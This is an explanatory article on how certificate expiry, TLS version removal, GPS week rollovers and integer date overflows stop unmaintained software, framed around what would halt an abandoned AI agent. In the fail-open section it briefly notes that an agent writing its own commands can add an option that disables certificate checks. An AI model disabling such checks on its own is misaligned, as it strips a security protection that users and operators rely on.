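# Certificate expiry, protocol removal and date rollovers in unmaintained software, and which of them would stop an abandoned AI agent

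## How dates, certificates and protocol versions can stop a program

Software can stop working on a particular date even if nobody has changed it. An iPhone 4 could open websites normally on 29 September 2021, but two days later it showed warnings instead of many of the same sites. A root certificate, one of the files a device uses to tell genuine websites from fakes, had expired on 30 September, and Apple no longer made updates that would have given the phone a newer one. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites, used the iPhone 4 as an example in *DST Root CA X3 Expiration (September 2021)*, its notice preparing users for the change.

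Unmaintained software still runs but receives no updates, either because none exist, as with the iPhone 4, or because nobody installs them, as on a forgotten server whose maker still publishes them. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by running commands or reading web pages. An abandoned agent is one that keeps running after its operator has stopped attending to it. Its software may still be maintained, because the machine it runs on may install updates automatically. Unmaintained software isn't necessarily abandoned either, since many people look after equipment that has had no update in ten years.

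### Three kinds of time-based failure

A time-based failure occurs when the date, or a change that other people make on a particular date, breaks software that has not changed. It can happen in three ways, and the practical difference between them is who could have postponed the failure.

A certificate is a signed file that binds a name, such as a web address, to a cryptographic key, and an organisation called a certificate authority (CA) issues it. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) defines the format that the web uses, in which every certificate is valid from a start date, notBefore, through an end date, notAfter. The CA's signature covers both dates, so nobody else can change them. To postpone the failure, the CA has to sign a new certificate and someone has to install it. For a website's certificate, that is the website's operator. For a root certificate, which is the CA's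 own and which client software trusts because a copy came with the software, it is whoever ships updates to the client. A CA can also get a cross-sign, a second signature from an older CA, which lets software that trusts only the older root accept a newer one. The end date can be set far in the future. The profile specifies 31 December 9999 for certificates that should last as long as the device that holds them.

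Servers can also drop a protocol that a program depends on. TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts web connections and proves the server's identity, and a client and server can connect only if they support a common version of it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has deprecated versions 1.0 and 1.1. The current edition of the TLS 1.3 standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (RFC 9846, 2026), forbids their use. Servers can still accept them, however, and the standard even specifies bytes that a server must send if it does. An old client loses access to a website when the site's operator removes the last version the client supports, so it may lose websites one at a time over several years. Each operator can postpone that date for its own server, but the client's owner can only update the client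 or place a newer machine in between to translate.

Arithmetic needs no outside party at all. Computers commonly keep time as a count from a fixed starting point, and Unix systems count the seconds since the start of 1 January 1970. Many older programs hold that count in a signed 32-bit integer, a whole number written in 32 binary digits, of which one marks the sign. The other 31 digits give 2³¹ values from zero upwards, so the largest is

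2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647.

When a signed 32-bit count of seconds since 1970 passes its maximum of 2,147,483,647, the sign bit flips and the number becomes −2,147,483,648. In a program that uses this count for dates, the date jumps from 19 January 2038 to 13 December 1901. This jump is called a rollover, and every fixed-width counter has one, because *n* bits can hold only 2ⁿ values. Someone with the source code can postpone it by widening the counter to 64 bits and rebuilding the program, as long as the files and other programs it exchanges dates with are changed too. An owner without the source can only set the clock back, but certificates may then be rejected because their start dates appear to be in the future.

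Certificate dates through 2049 use two-digit years, and software has to read 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999 and 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049. Dates from 2050 use four digits. Cooper requires software to read both forms, so the switch should cause problems only in programs that ignored the rule.

### How a TLS connection uses the date

Almost everything a program does on the web starts with a TLS handshake, in which the two ends exchange messages to agree on keys and the server proves its identity. Rescorla's TLS 1.3 standard sets the order of the messages and leaves the detailed certificate checks to other standards, mainly Cooper's.

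1. The client, the program that opens the connection, sends a message called ClientHello. It lists the TLS versions that the client supports, in order of preference, along with the encryption algorithms, key-exchange methods and types of signature that it can handle.
2. The server picks from these lists and replies with a ServerHello. It may choose only a version that the client offered. Where the lists have nothing in common, the server has to break off.
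3. The server sends its own certificate, followed by the intermediate certificates that link it to a root. It may leave out the root, which is of no use to a client that does not already have it. The server also sends a signature made with the private key that belongs to its certificate, because anyone can copy a certificate and only the owner has the key.
4. The client tries to build a chain from the server's certificate, through the intermediates, to a root in its trust store, the list of root certificates that the device or program accepts.
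5. The client goes along the chain and checks, for each certificate, that the signature is genuine, that the issuer's name matches, that the issuer has not revoked it and that the current time lies between its two dates. It also compares the name in the server's certificate with the address it set out to reach.
6. If everything holds, each side confirms the handshake and data starts to flow.

Where a connection fails depends on the cause. If the server no longer supports the client's version of TLS, the connection ends at the server's first reply with an alert such as "protocol_version" or "handshake_failure". If the trust store lacks the right root certificate, chain building fails and the alert is "unknown_ca". A date outside the certificate's validity period gives "certificate_expired", which also covers a certificate that is not yet valid.

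*Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) analysed Chrome error reports that each contain two certificate chains, one sent by the server and one built by the browser. The two can differ, because a browser that receives a chain to an unfamiliar root may look for another path to a root it trusts. Few clients do this, according to the security researcher Scott Helme (*lets encrypt root expiration post mortem*). So one program can accept a website's certificate while another rejects it, even on the same machine with the same roots and clock.

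### The client's own clock

The date check uses whatever time the client has. Cooper's procedure takes the current date and time as one of its nine inputs, and no step tests whether that time is right. Working code follows the same pattern. BoringSSL's *verify certificate chain* (2026), part of the TLS library that Google maintains for its own products, contains a function that receives a certificate and a time and records an error if the time falls outside the certificate's validity period. The caller chooses where that time comes from.

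Suppose a website has a 90-day certificate, the term that Let's Encrypt used in 2021, which runs from 1 November 2026 to 30 January 2027. A client connects on 5 December 2026. If its clock is a year slow, the certificate appears not to be valid yet, and if its clock is a year fast, the certificate appears to have expired. The certificate is valid in both cases, and the website's operator can do nothing for this visitor. A clock that is two weeks out would do no harm on that day, because 21 November and 19 December are both inside the certificate's period. But a clock more than 90 days out, in either direction, makes every 90-day certificate look invalid, whenever the CA signed it, because the error is longer than the certificate's life.

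A 32-bit rollover can appear as a certificate error, because a program that reads the year as 1901 will treat every certificate on the web as not yet valid.

A machine with a badly wrong clock also cannot easily correct it over the web. *Sane time*, a design note for Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, explains that a client needs the time to check a certificate, so it cannot count on a TLS connection to fetch the time. Chromium's developers therefore built a time server that works over plain HTTP, the web's unencrypted protocol. It signs each answer together with a random number from the client, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as new. Acer and colleagues explain that Chrome sent its error reports over plain HTTP for a similar reason, with the contents encrypted, because a report about a wrong clock might otherwise never have arrived. Most computers avoid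 this problem by setting their clocks through the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which in its ordinary form does not use TLS. This matters most on small computers such as many models of the Raspberry Pi, which have no battery-powered clock and have to get the time from outside at every start.

Wrong clocks were a common cause of certificate errors on machines that people were using. Acer and colleagues studied 361 million error reports that Chrome users sent between April 2016 and March 2017. More than half of the errors came from the user's device or network, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had looked only at misconfigured servers. Wrong clocks and missing intermediate certificates were the biggest single causes on Windows and Android. The reports are almost ten years old and came from volunteers, and they count errors, so they don't show what share of the world's clocks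 is wrong.

### Fail open and fail closed

When a check fails, a program either stops (it "fails closed") or continues anyway (it "fails open"), depending on its code or configuration. Failing closed keeps impostors out, but it also stops the program when nothing is wrong except the date. A program that fails open keeps running without that protection.

The TLS standard (Rescorla) lets the designers of the protocols that run on top of TLS decide how to interpret certificates. If a server asks for a client's certificate and receives an unacceptable one, it may end the handshake or continue and treat the client as unidentified. When a site's certificate fails a browser's check, the browser replaces the page with a warning, which the user can often click through. An unattended program just gets an error. Many command-line tools also have an option that turns the certificate check off, so whether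 they reject a bad certificate depends on how they are called. An agent that writes its own commands can add the option itself.

Some old devices keep accepting a root certificate after it expires. Cooper's standard procedure for checking a certificate chain takes the root as an input. If the root is supplied as a self-signed certificate, that certificate is not part of the chain being checked, so the procedure never compares its end date with the clock. Helme writes that old devices were unlikely to add this check themselves, whereas modern ones do. This difference is why Let's Encrypt could exempt old Android phones from the 2021 root expiry.

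An expired certificate can still pass the expiry check if the computer's clock is wrong. Chromium's developers point out that an attacker who controls the clock can make Chrome accept one.

### Where a date can reach an agent

An agent depends on other software besides its model, which may be hosted or local. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and the agent calls it over the internet after a TLS handshake. A local model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are stored on the machine that runs the agent, so the agent can produce text without a connection.

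| Part | What it does for the agent | How a date can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| System clock | Supplies the time for every date check | It drifts, loses its time source or rolls over |
| TLS library | Conducts the handshake | Servers drop the versions or algorithms that it supports |
| Trust store | Holds the roots that the agent's software accepts | Its roots expire, or websites move to roots that it lacks |
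| Hosted model | Generates the agent's text and choices of action | The provider changes its certificates or protocols, or retires the model |
| Local model | Does the same work on the agent's own machine | The weights have no end date, but the program that runs them may depend on the clock |
| Web tools | Search, download files and call other services | Every service has its own certificates and its own timetable for dropping old protocols |
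| Certificate that the agent serves | Proves the agent's identity to those who connect to it | It expires unless something renews it |

A machine often has several copies of the same component. A Python program commonly comes with its own list of root certificates, separate from the operating system's, and a browser that the agent controls may come with both a list of roots and a TLS library. Updating one copy doesn't update the others, so an agent's browser may stop working while its command line still works, or the reverse.

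The served certificate matters only for agents that other people or programs connect to, for instance through a website the agent runs. The agent's machine is then the server, and the visitor's software checks the certificate's dates using the visitor's clock and trust store. ACME, a protocol for obtaining and renewing certificates automatically, allows the certificate to be replaced with nobody present, as long as the renewal program on the machine can still reach the CA and complete its requests.

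## 1999 to 2022: GPS week rollovers and other date overflows

Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites broadcast the time along with their positions, because a receiver calculates its own position from how long each signal took to arrive. The original civil signal gives a week number and the time elapsed in that week, but no year, and the receiver converts these into a calendar date. The week number has 10 bits, so it runs from 0 to 1,023 and then starts again at 0. This rollover happens every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years.

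The week count began on 6 January 1980. The US government's page *GPS Week Number Rollover* puts the first rollover in August 1999, the second at 23:59:42 UTC on 6 April 2019 and the next on 20 November 2038. The second came just before midnight because GPS time leaves out the leap seconds that timekeepers occasionally add to UTC to keep it in step with the earth's rotation. By 2019, GPS time was 18 seconds ahead.

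Newer GPS signals have a 13-bit week number, which covers 8,192 weeks, or 157 years, and won't roll over until 2137. Only receivers that can decode those signals benefit. According to *A GPSD time warp* (Edge, 2021), some satellites did not yet send the newer signals in 2021.

### How a receiver works out the year

A receiver that stays switched on can notice the week number fall from 1,023 to 0 and add 1,024 from then on. One that has spent years in a drawer has nothing to compare the number with. Makers therefore often store a base week in the firmware, the software built into the device, and the receiver assumes that the present is never earlier than that week. If *B* is the base week, counted from January 1980, and *w* is the number in the signal, the full week number is

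W = B + ((w − B) mod 1,024),

where "mod 1,024" means the remainder, from 0 to 1,023, after division by 1,024. The formula picks the first week on or after *B* that matches the signal.

Tubby (2019), in *gpsd rolls back to 1999*, gives a real rule of this kind, which went into a GPS driver for time servers about six months before the 1999 rollover. If the week number was 990 or lower, the driver added 1,024. That is the same as a base week of 991, which began on 3 January 1999. When the satellites sent week 5 in September 1999, the driver calculated

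991 + ((5 − 991) mod 1,024) = 991 + 38 = 1,029,

and week 1,029 began on 26 September 1999, which is right. The rule continued to work until week 2,014, in August 2018. On 19 August 2018 week 2,015 began and the satellites sent 2,015 − 1,024 = 991. The rule adds nothing to 991, so a driver that still relied on it alone would have gone back to 3 January 1999. This is 33 weeks before the official rollover of April 2019.

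A receiver with a base week starts getting the date wrong 1,024 weeks after that week, regardless of when the satellites' counter rolls over. The Department of Homeland Security's *Upcoming Global Positioning System Week Number Rollover Event*, a memorandum for operators of critical infrastructure, warned that such devices might work through the April 2019 rollover and fail later, for instance 1,024 weeks after their firmware was created. Britain's Maritime & Coastguard Agency's *Safety Bulletin 13* (2019) gave ship operators a similar warning. Base weeks differ between receivers, so there is no single date after which all of them are safe. A receiver whose base week began on 22 April 2007 starts getting the date wrong on 6 December 2026.

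The iPhone 5 failed just before 00:00 UTC on 3 November 2019, seven months after the official rollover. Apple's *Update your iPhone 5 to resume using App Store, iCloud, email, web* told owners who had not updated in time that those services no longer worked. The failure came 1,024 weeks after 19 March 2000. If a base week of that date was the cause, it was already twelve years old when the phone went on sale in 2012, and buyers got about seven years of correct dates instead of nearly twenty.

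The calendar in some Acura cars with built-in navigation, from model years 2005 to 2012, rolled over in January 2022. Honda's *Clock Repair Procedure* (2022), a bulletin from Acura's parent company, explains that the date went from 2 January 2022 back to 19 May 2002, exactly 1,024 weeks. Neither owners nor dealers can correct the date. The time of day recovered on 17 August 2022, when by the same arithmetic the calendar reached 1 January 2003, but it was usually an hour out because the system changed to and from daylight saving time on the wrong days.

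### April 2019

The best-documented failure on the official date was in New York City, where NYCWiN, the city's own wireless data network, went down on 6 April 2019 and was not fully back until 17 April. Its radio sites needed closely matched time and frequency to work together, and they got both from GPS receivers. According to Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), which the city commissioned, the network's control centre began to receive alerts that night that sites had lost their lock on the satellites. The sites kept running on stored time and position data, but as this expired they lost synchronisation with each other and went down one by one.

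The receivers ran outdated firmware. A corrected version was on sale before April, and the Department of Homeland Security had issued a warning a year earlier. But the contractor, Northrop Grumman, would have had to send someone to every site to install the update, and according to Gartner, the company never offered the city that option. New York had been planning for years to close the network, and Gartner lists the slow replacement as a cause. Gartner relied on documents and 51 interviews and did no forensic examination, so the technical cause is the one the city and its contractor reported.

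The outage affected about ten city agencies. The Associated Press (2019) reported that it disrupted traffic lights at 13,000 intersections, knocked out 40 police licence-plate readers and affected wireless water-meter readers. The mayor said there had been no serious impact.

Boeing said that a limited number of its 787s displayed the wrong date, and GPS World's *GPS Week Rollover grounds Aussie weather balloons, Boeing planes* reports that this led to temporary groundings in China. According to a press report reproduced by the RNT Foundation, a navigation and timing group, a KLM flight left Amsterdam seven hours late, and as many as 15 Boeing 777s and 787s in China had delays or cancellations. Those figures come partly from social media. Australia's weather bureau also stopped launching its balloons, normally 56 a day from 38 places, because the rollover had disrupted the tracking equipment.

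A wrong week number can also make it harder for a receiver to find the satellites. The receiver decides where to look using an almanac, a table of the satellites' approximate orbits labelled with a week number. Honeywell's *Service Information Letter Briefing* explains that a receiver that misreads the week will not recognise a newer almanac and may take longer to get a position. Honeywell had tested its aircraft sensors and told operators that the sensors would work to specification, but GPS World found Honeywell equipment in every affected aircraft reported by then, and the company issued an update. The sensors may have worked while another unit converted the date wrongly, but the published accounts do not show whether this happened.

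### The gpsd fault of October 2021

Gpsd is an open-source program that reads GPS receivers and passes position and time to other software, including the time servers that other computers use to set their clocks. It has long had to correct receivers that misjudge the year. *GPS WKRO workaround* (Miller, 2019) describes one method. The satellites also send the current number of leap seconds, which had only ever increased, so a count of 18 indicates a recent date rather than one in 1999. Gary Miller, the program's maintainer, used this to correct some Garmin receivers whose dates were exactly 1,024 weeks behind. The fix also moved the dates of 75 of the project's older test recordings into the present.

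Another check that used leap seconds caused the fault. Miller expected a nineteenth leap second by 31 December 2022, so he made gpsd treat any later week number as a mistake if there had been fewer than 19 leap seconds, and subtract 1,024 from it. But he wrote the last week of 2022 as 2,180 instead of 2,242. Week 2,180 ended on 23 October 2021. The next day, gpsd would change the correct week, 2,181, to 1,157, which began on 10 March 2002. The intended number would only have postponed the fault to 1 January 2023, because no leap second had been added by then.

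Zeimetz (2021) told a security mailing list that the faulty change dates from 8 October 2019 and affected versions 3.20 to 3.22. Stephen Williams, who maintained his own variant of gpsd, had found the problem on 21 July 2021. Miller corrected the code three days later, and version 3.23 followed in August. The project had too few volunteers to maintain several versions at once, so Miller did not fix the older ones. Each Linux distribution therefore had to decide whether to copy the correction. The US government also posted a warning on its GPS page.

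Ten days before 24 October 2021, a user of version 3.22 with hundreds of devices in the field asked whether they would all fail. Miller (2021) wrote in *Issue 144 GPSD time will jump back 1024 weeks at after week=2180* that this depended on the receiver. Receivers that sent only standard NMEA text messages were probably safe. Those from u-blox and other makers with their own message formats were exposed, because gpsd used the faulty function for them. Miller expected a lot of trouble on the day.

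Little of it showed up in public. Operators of the NTP Pool, a volunteer network of public time servers, discussed it in Marco's *NTP (GPSd) : Back to 2002 at Oct 24th?*, and one of them found two servers that might have been affected. Time servers normally consult several sources and discard one that disagrees with the rest. Another participant warned that some servers might ignore the sudden jump while running but accept the false date after a restart. The pool's figures don't cover private networks or equipment in the field, where gpsd usually cannot be seen from the internet.

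Some machines were unaffected because their software was out of date. Two operators in the same discussion were running version 3.17, which predated the faulty change, and had nothing to fix. The fault could affect an unattended machine only if its last update fell within a period of about nineteen months.

### Exchange and the two-digit year

Microsoft Exchange, a mail server that many organisations run on their own machines, stopped delivering mail on 1 January 2022. Its malware scanner downloads updates whose numbers begin with the date. The first update of 2022 was number 2201010001, made up of the year 22, month 01, day 01 and a four-digit serial number. The software tried to store this as a signed 32-bit integer, whose maximum value is 2,147,483,647. Update numbers had stayed below that limit through 2021.

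Microsoft's *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* (2022) reproduces the resulting error, "Can't convert "2201010001" to long". The scanner crashed, and Exchange failed closed, holding messages in its queues instead of sending them on unscanned. Some administrators made it fail open by turning off scanning to get their mail moving.

Microsoft published a script the same day. It deleted the scanner's files and fetched an update numbered 2112330001, which represents 33 December 2021 and is small enough to fit. Someone had to run the script, or do the same steps manually, on each affected server. Microsoft's *Email stuck in queue starting from "2022/1/1 00:01:00 UTC+0"* lists the later releases of Exchange 2016 and 2019 that included a lasting fix.

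Here too, servers that had taken no updates were unaffected. Microsoft told owners of machines without internet access that they did not need to do anything, since those machines had never downloaded the new number. One administrator reported no trouble on a server whose scanner number was 1603190004, which by the same pattern dates from March 2016. But an unattended server that still updated its scanner downloaded the bad number automatically, and a person then had to remove it.

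The failures of January 2020 came from an old fix for the Y2K bug. Before 2000, many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and took 00 to mean 1900. An easy fix was to choose a pivot year, so that numbers below the pivot belonged to the 2000s and the rest to the 1900s. Two-digit years in certificates work the same way. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* explains how programmers could use a pivot to postpone the problem by one, ten or twenty years. Where they had chosen 20, the fix stopped working on 1 January 2020. Parking meters and payment systems failed, and a wrestling game, *WWE 2K20*, stopped working at midnight, according to a *New Scientist* article quoted in Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020).

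Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* describes the same limit in a program that kept running. Splunk collects and searches the logs of other software, and finds each entry's date by matching the text against a set of patterns. For two-digit years, the pattern accepted numbers beginning with 9, 0 or 1, which covers 1990 to 2019. From 2020, an unpatched copy would not recognise the year and could record the entry under a wrong date. Wrong dates affected search results and how long Splunk kept the data. Customers could not correct the dates afterwards, so they had to install the patch and load the data again.

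A second pattern in the same file recognised Unix times (seconds since 1970) only if they began with 10 to 15, or with 9 for older dates. The count passed that range on 13 September 2020, when it reached 1,600,000,000. Splunk's patch added one more digit to each pattern. By the same arithmetic, the patched file accepts two-digit years until the end of 2029, but accepted Unix times only until 14 November 2023, when the count reached 1,700,000,000. A copy with this patch and no later one would have failed again about four years after its repair.

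### What a wrong date does to other software

Exchange and the wrestling game stopped working. Gpsd, Splunk and the Acura clock kept working but passed on a false date, and the damage depended on what other software did with it. The November 2019 rollover, for example, affected the iPhone 5 and other iPhones and iPads from 2012 and earlier. Apple's *Update your iPhone or iPad software if you're experiencing issues with location* warns owners of the other devices only about inaccurate positions. On the iPhone 5, the rollover also stopped web browsing, email and the App Store, which Apple describes as functions that need the correct date. A phone with its clock set to 2000 will reject today's certificates as not yet valid.

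The iPhone 5 could also no longer update over the air, so the owner had to connect it to a computer to repair it. In the Acura cars, most of the problems were cosmetic, such as past destinations listed in the wrong order, but the AcuraLink online service stopped connecting because of the date the car sent to its server.

Logins can fail in the same way. One-time passwords, such as those shown in a phone app, depend on the current time, and so does Kerberos, which many company networks use to identify users. In *Keeping Track of Time*, Tok (2021) advised security teams to suspect a clock showing March 2002 if people suddenly could not log in after 24 October 2021.

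Most ordinary computers are less directly exposed to these faults because they set their clocks over the network. There seems to be no worldwide count of computers that take the time directly from GPS. The nearest figure comes from an NTP Pool discussion just before the gpsd fault, in which one participant counted 187 working servers in the pool's British section. Of these, 43 were stratum 1, meaning that they were attached to a reference clock, often a GPS receiver, and the other 144 took their time from other servers. The share among computers in general must be much lower, because people who run time servers are far more likely to own a GPS receiver. A faulty receiver can still affect other computers through a server that relies on it. The danger is greatest on a private network where every machine follows one GPS-based server and has no other source to compare it with.

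## 2018 to 2026: the removal of TLS 1.0 and 1.1

Between 2017 and 2026, many of the largest internet services stopped accepting TLS 1.0 and 1.1, and software that supported nothing newer lost access to them. These old clients failed because other people reconfigured servers, unlike the GPS receivers and mail servers that failed between 1999 and 2022 because of numbers in their own software.

### Why the old versions had to go

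TLS 1.0 came out in 1999, 1.1 in 2006, 1.2 in 2008 and 1.3 in 2018. The IETF formally retired the two oldest in RFC 8996. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021), as that RFC is titled, explains that both versions check whether anyone has altered the handshake by using SHA-1, a hash function that condenses any message into a short fingerprint. An attacker could defeat that check with 2⁷⁷ operations, too few by modern standards, and push the connection down to weaker settings. Neither version lets the client and server agree on a better hash, so the only remedy was a newer version. TLS 1.0 also started its encrypted records in a predictable way, which TLS 1.1 corrected.

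These weaknesses did not make connections easy to break into. DigiCert (2018), a certificate authority, wrote that TLS 1.1 had no known protocol vulnerabilities of its own. In its *Update on retirement of TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 versions* (2024), Microsoft made a similar point about its own implementation of both versions. In *TLS 1.2 to become the minimum TLS protocol level*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, cited customers who wanted simpler regulatory compliance, and the shrinking number who still used the old versions, as reasons for dropping them. The owner of an old client could not have used the state of the cryptography to predict when the client would fail, because the date depended mostly on outside rules and on how many customers each operator was willing to cut off.

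### When client and server share no version

Clients older than TLS 1.3 send the server a single number, the highest version they support, rather than a list of versions. The server replies with that version or a lower one. If the client's highest version is 1.0 and the server's minimum is 1.2, they have no version in common, and under RFC 8996 the server must send a "protocol_version" alert and close the connection.

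Retrying a failed handshake does not help a client that needs a higher TLS version. Some browsers used to retry, but only with a lower version number, because certain servers broke off when they received a number they did not recognise. Ristic (2016), whose SSL Pulse project surveyed the TLS settings of about 150,000 popular websites, wrote that such servers were becoming rare. RFC 8996 prohibits falling back to TLS 1.0 or 1.1.

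Some providers completed the old handshake and then refused the request that followed, which gives the program a different error. AWS (2021) announced that old clients calling its FIPS endpoints, the addresses for customers bound by US federal encryption rules, would get an HTTP 503 "Service Unavailable" reply. A 503 normally means a temporary problem, so an unattended program might keep retrying for years. On App Engine, Google Cloud's service for hosting applications, an old client may be able to connect to an application at a custom domain but have its requests blocked.

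### Card payments and developer services

The payment-card industry set the first widely felt deadline. Its standards body, PCI SSC, writes the security rules for businesses that handle card payments, and it originally required them to stop using TLS 1.0 by June 2016. Six months before that date, after "significant feedback", it moved the deadline to 30 June 2018, as it announced in *PCI Security Standards Council Revises Date for Migrating Off Vulnerable SSL* (2015). Businesses could still use TLS 1.1 after the new deadline, although PCI SSC's *Are You Ready for 30 June 2018?* strongly encouraged 1.2. PCI SSC also made an exception for payment terminals already in use, but barred the old versions from new ones.

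The deadline affected many sites besides shops. Fastly runs a content delivery network, which serves websites from its own machines on behalf of their owners. It adopted the same date for its whole network in *Update to our TLS 1.0 and 1.1 deprecation plan*. One of its customers was the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which Python's installer, pip, downloads software. In *Announcement*, Stufft (2017) warned Python users that some related sites would drop the old versions on 30 April 2017 and the rest on 30 June 2018.

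From 22 March 2018, PyPI's operators rehearsed the cut-off by refusing old clients for the first ten minutes of every hour, with an HTTP 403 error and an explanation. Stufft (2018), in *TLS support policy & PyPI communications*, planned to lengthen these outages until they were continuous, because after Fastly's cut-off an old client would get only an obscure error from its TLS library. On 16 April, according to *New PyPI launched, legacy PyPI shutting down April 30* (2018), the index redirected pip to a rewritten site. That site did not support TLS 1.0 or 1.1, so old clients lost access to the index about eleven weeks before the announced date.

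GitHub, where developers store and share code, moved first. Its *Discontinue support for weak cryptographic standards* (2017) gave a year's notice of a cut-off on 1 February 2018, and its *Weak cryptographic standards removal notice* (2018) postponed this by a week. On 8 February GitHub switched the old versions off for one hour as a trial. Two weeks later it removed them permanently for web pages, the API and Git connections over HTTPS, according to its *Weak cryptographic standards removed* (2018). SecurityWeek expected the change to affect unmaintained older systems that still connected to GitHub.

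An operator who sees a job fail for an hour during a trial outage can look up the reason and update the client before the protocol is removed. On an abandoned machine nobody makes the update, so the client will fail again.

### Browsers and RFC 8996

In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in the first half of 2020. Mozilla turned them off in Firefox 74 in March 2020, then turned them back on so that people could reach government websites with information about the pandemic. Firefox 78 dropped them again at the end of June, and Chrome 84 followed in July.

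The removal mainly affected old servers. A current browser could no longer normally open the settings page of a printer or router that offered only TLS 1.0. Old clients were affected less directly, though website operators now had one less reason to keep supporting them. Many operators still did nothing. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet security, found in 2021 that the share of web servers accepting the old versions had barely changed in six months.

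RFC 8996 followed in March 2021. It changed the IETF's earlier advice that software "should not" negotiate the old versions to "must not", and amended more than 80 earlier standards that mentioned them, including those for email and internet telephony. Moriarty and Farrell acknowledged that the rule would break connections to the remaining old systems. The IETF cannot disable the old versions itself, so they left operators to weigh how quickly to adopt the rule. GitHub and PyPI had dropped the old versions three years earlier, and the largest cloud providers took up to five years after the RFC to do the same.

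### The cloud providers

AWS finished removing TLS 1.0 and 1.1 from its FIPS endpoints in May 2021. For the rest of its APIs, the interfaces through which programs control its services, it told customers to update their clients by 28 June 2023. It planned to complete the removal by the end of that year but finished on 27 February 2024. More than 99% of its customers already used TLS 1.2 or later. AWS warned the others by email and on a dashboard, but cautioned that it might miss clients that connected less than once a month, and it could not warn anonymous users.

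Microsoft postponed more often. Its *TLS 1.2 to become the minimum TLS version for Azure Storage* (2023) announced that its cloud storage service would refuse old clients from 1 November 2024. Petri's *Microsoft Moves to Retire TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in Azure Blob Storage* traces two postponements, first by a year and then to 3 February 2026. LuisFilipe's *Azure Storage* (2024), a guide for Microsoft's customers, explains how to find the clients at risk. Shortly before the final date, a reader commented on the guide that their company had not yet tried to deal with the problem. Neowin's *Microsoft ends Azure Blob Storage support for legacy TLS versions today* reported the cut-off on the day. Microsoft had also moved the date for its Azure databases from August 2024 to 31 August 2025.

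| Service | Date first announced | Old versions refused | Years after TLS 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1 February 2018 | February 2018 | 9½ |
| PyPI | 30 June 2018 | April 2018 | 9½ |
| Card payments (TLS 1.0 only) | June 2016 | 30 June 2018 | 10 |
| Chrome | First half of 2020 | July 2020 | 12 |
| AWS APIs | During 2023 | February 2024 | 15½ |
| Azure databases | August 2024 | 31 August 2025 | 17 |
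| Azure Storage | 1 November 2024 | 3 February 2026 | 17½ |
| Tencent Cloud API | 1 July 2026 | In batches from that date | 18 |

The last row comes from Tencent Cloud's *Announcement on Discontinuation of Support for TLS 1.0/1.1* (2026). Google has no single removal date. A customer's forum post, *End of support for TLS1.0/TLS1.1*, mentions a Google email that set March 2026 as the date for App Engine. But in April 2026 Google stated that some of its services still accepted the old versions, to support people with older devices or behind old network equipment.

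### How one old client loses its services

Suppose somebody wrote a script in 2011 that supports nothing newer than TLS 1.0 and left it running. It would have lost access to the main host for Python package files in 2017, GitHub and PyPI in early 2018, the AWS APIs by February 2024 and Azure Storage in February 2026. Some Google services might still accept its connections. Testing the script against one service would have shown little about whether it still worked with the others.

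Removal dates can differ even within one company. AWS updated its own endpoints one at a time and did not change those that customers had created for their own users. A forum answer, *End of support of TLS1.0/1.1 for API Gateway endpoints with AWS domains*, explains that those customers choose which TLS versions to accept.

One decision by a hosting company or content delivery network can also lock an old client out of thousands of websites on the same day, because many owners leave their TLS settings to these providers. In *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a million domains from eleven places around the world between July 2025 and March 2026. They judged that an infrastructure provider probably controlled the settings of about 61% of the 684,494 domains that accepted TLS 1.3 every time.

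### The software left behind

The versions in the table come mainly from Tencent Cloud's notice, with additions from AWS and Petri.

| Software | Versions that could not use TLS 1.2, or had it off by default |
|---|---|
| OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library | Before 1.0.1, released in 2012 |
| Python 2.7 | Before 2.7.9, and later copies that used an old OpenSSL |
| Java 7 | Before update 95, and off by default until update 131 |
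| .NET Framework | Before 4.5; AWS advised 4.6.2 or later |
| PHP | Before 5.6 |
| Android | Before 4.1, and off by default for apps until 5.0 |
| Windows | Windows 7 and early Windows Server had it off by default |

Versions of .NET before 4.6.2 were the most common old clients that AWS saw. Where TLS 1.2 was supported but turned off, somebody could turn it on, but an unattended machine had nobody to do so. A program could also fail on a machine whose library supported TLS 1.2 if a programmer had written "TLS 1.0" into its code.

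A recent version of a program can also have an obsolete TLS library, as Python on the Mac did in 2018. Python uses whatever TLS library it comes with. According to a discussion among its developers, *Impending silent breakage of pip / macOS likely to cause severe confusion*, the copy of Python built into macOS before 10.13 used Apple's very old OpenSSL, and so did the 2.7 installer that python.org offered in early 2018. About 6% of the previous week's PyPI downloads to Macs would have failed after the cut-off.

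Version 9.0.3 of pip fixed the problem, but an old copy of pip that had missed the deadline could no longer download it from PyPI. *Mac users, upgrade to pip 9.0.3 (due to TLS deprecation)* gave instructions for getting it with curl, a separate download program. Other software that updates itself over TLS can get stuck in the same way, because it can't connect to download the update that would fix its connection.

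### What still accepts TLS 1.0 and 1.1

Hardly any traffic uses TLS 1.0 or 1.1 now. TechnologyChecker's *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) gives provisional figures from Cloudflare, another large content delivery network. TLS 1.3 accounted for 72.70% of its traffic, QUIC (a newer transport protocol that includes TLS 1.3) for 21.19% and TLS 1.2 for 6.10%. The remaining 0.01% or so is within rounding error. These figures probably leave out clients that servers refuse, so they don't show how many old machines still try to connect.

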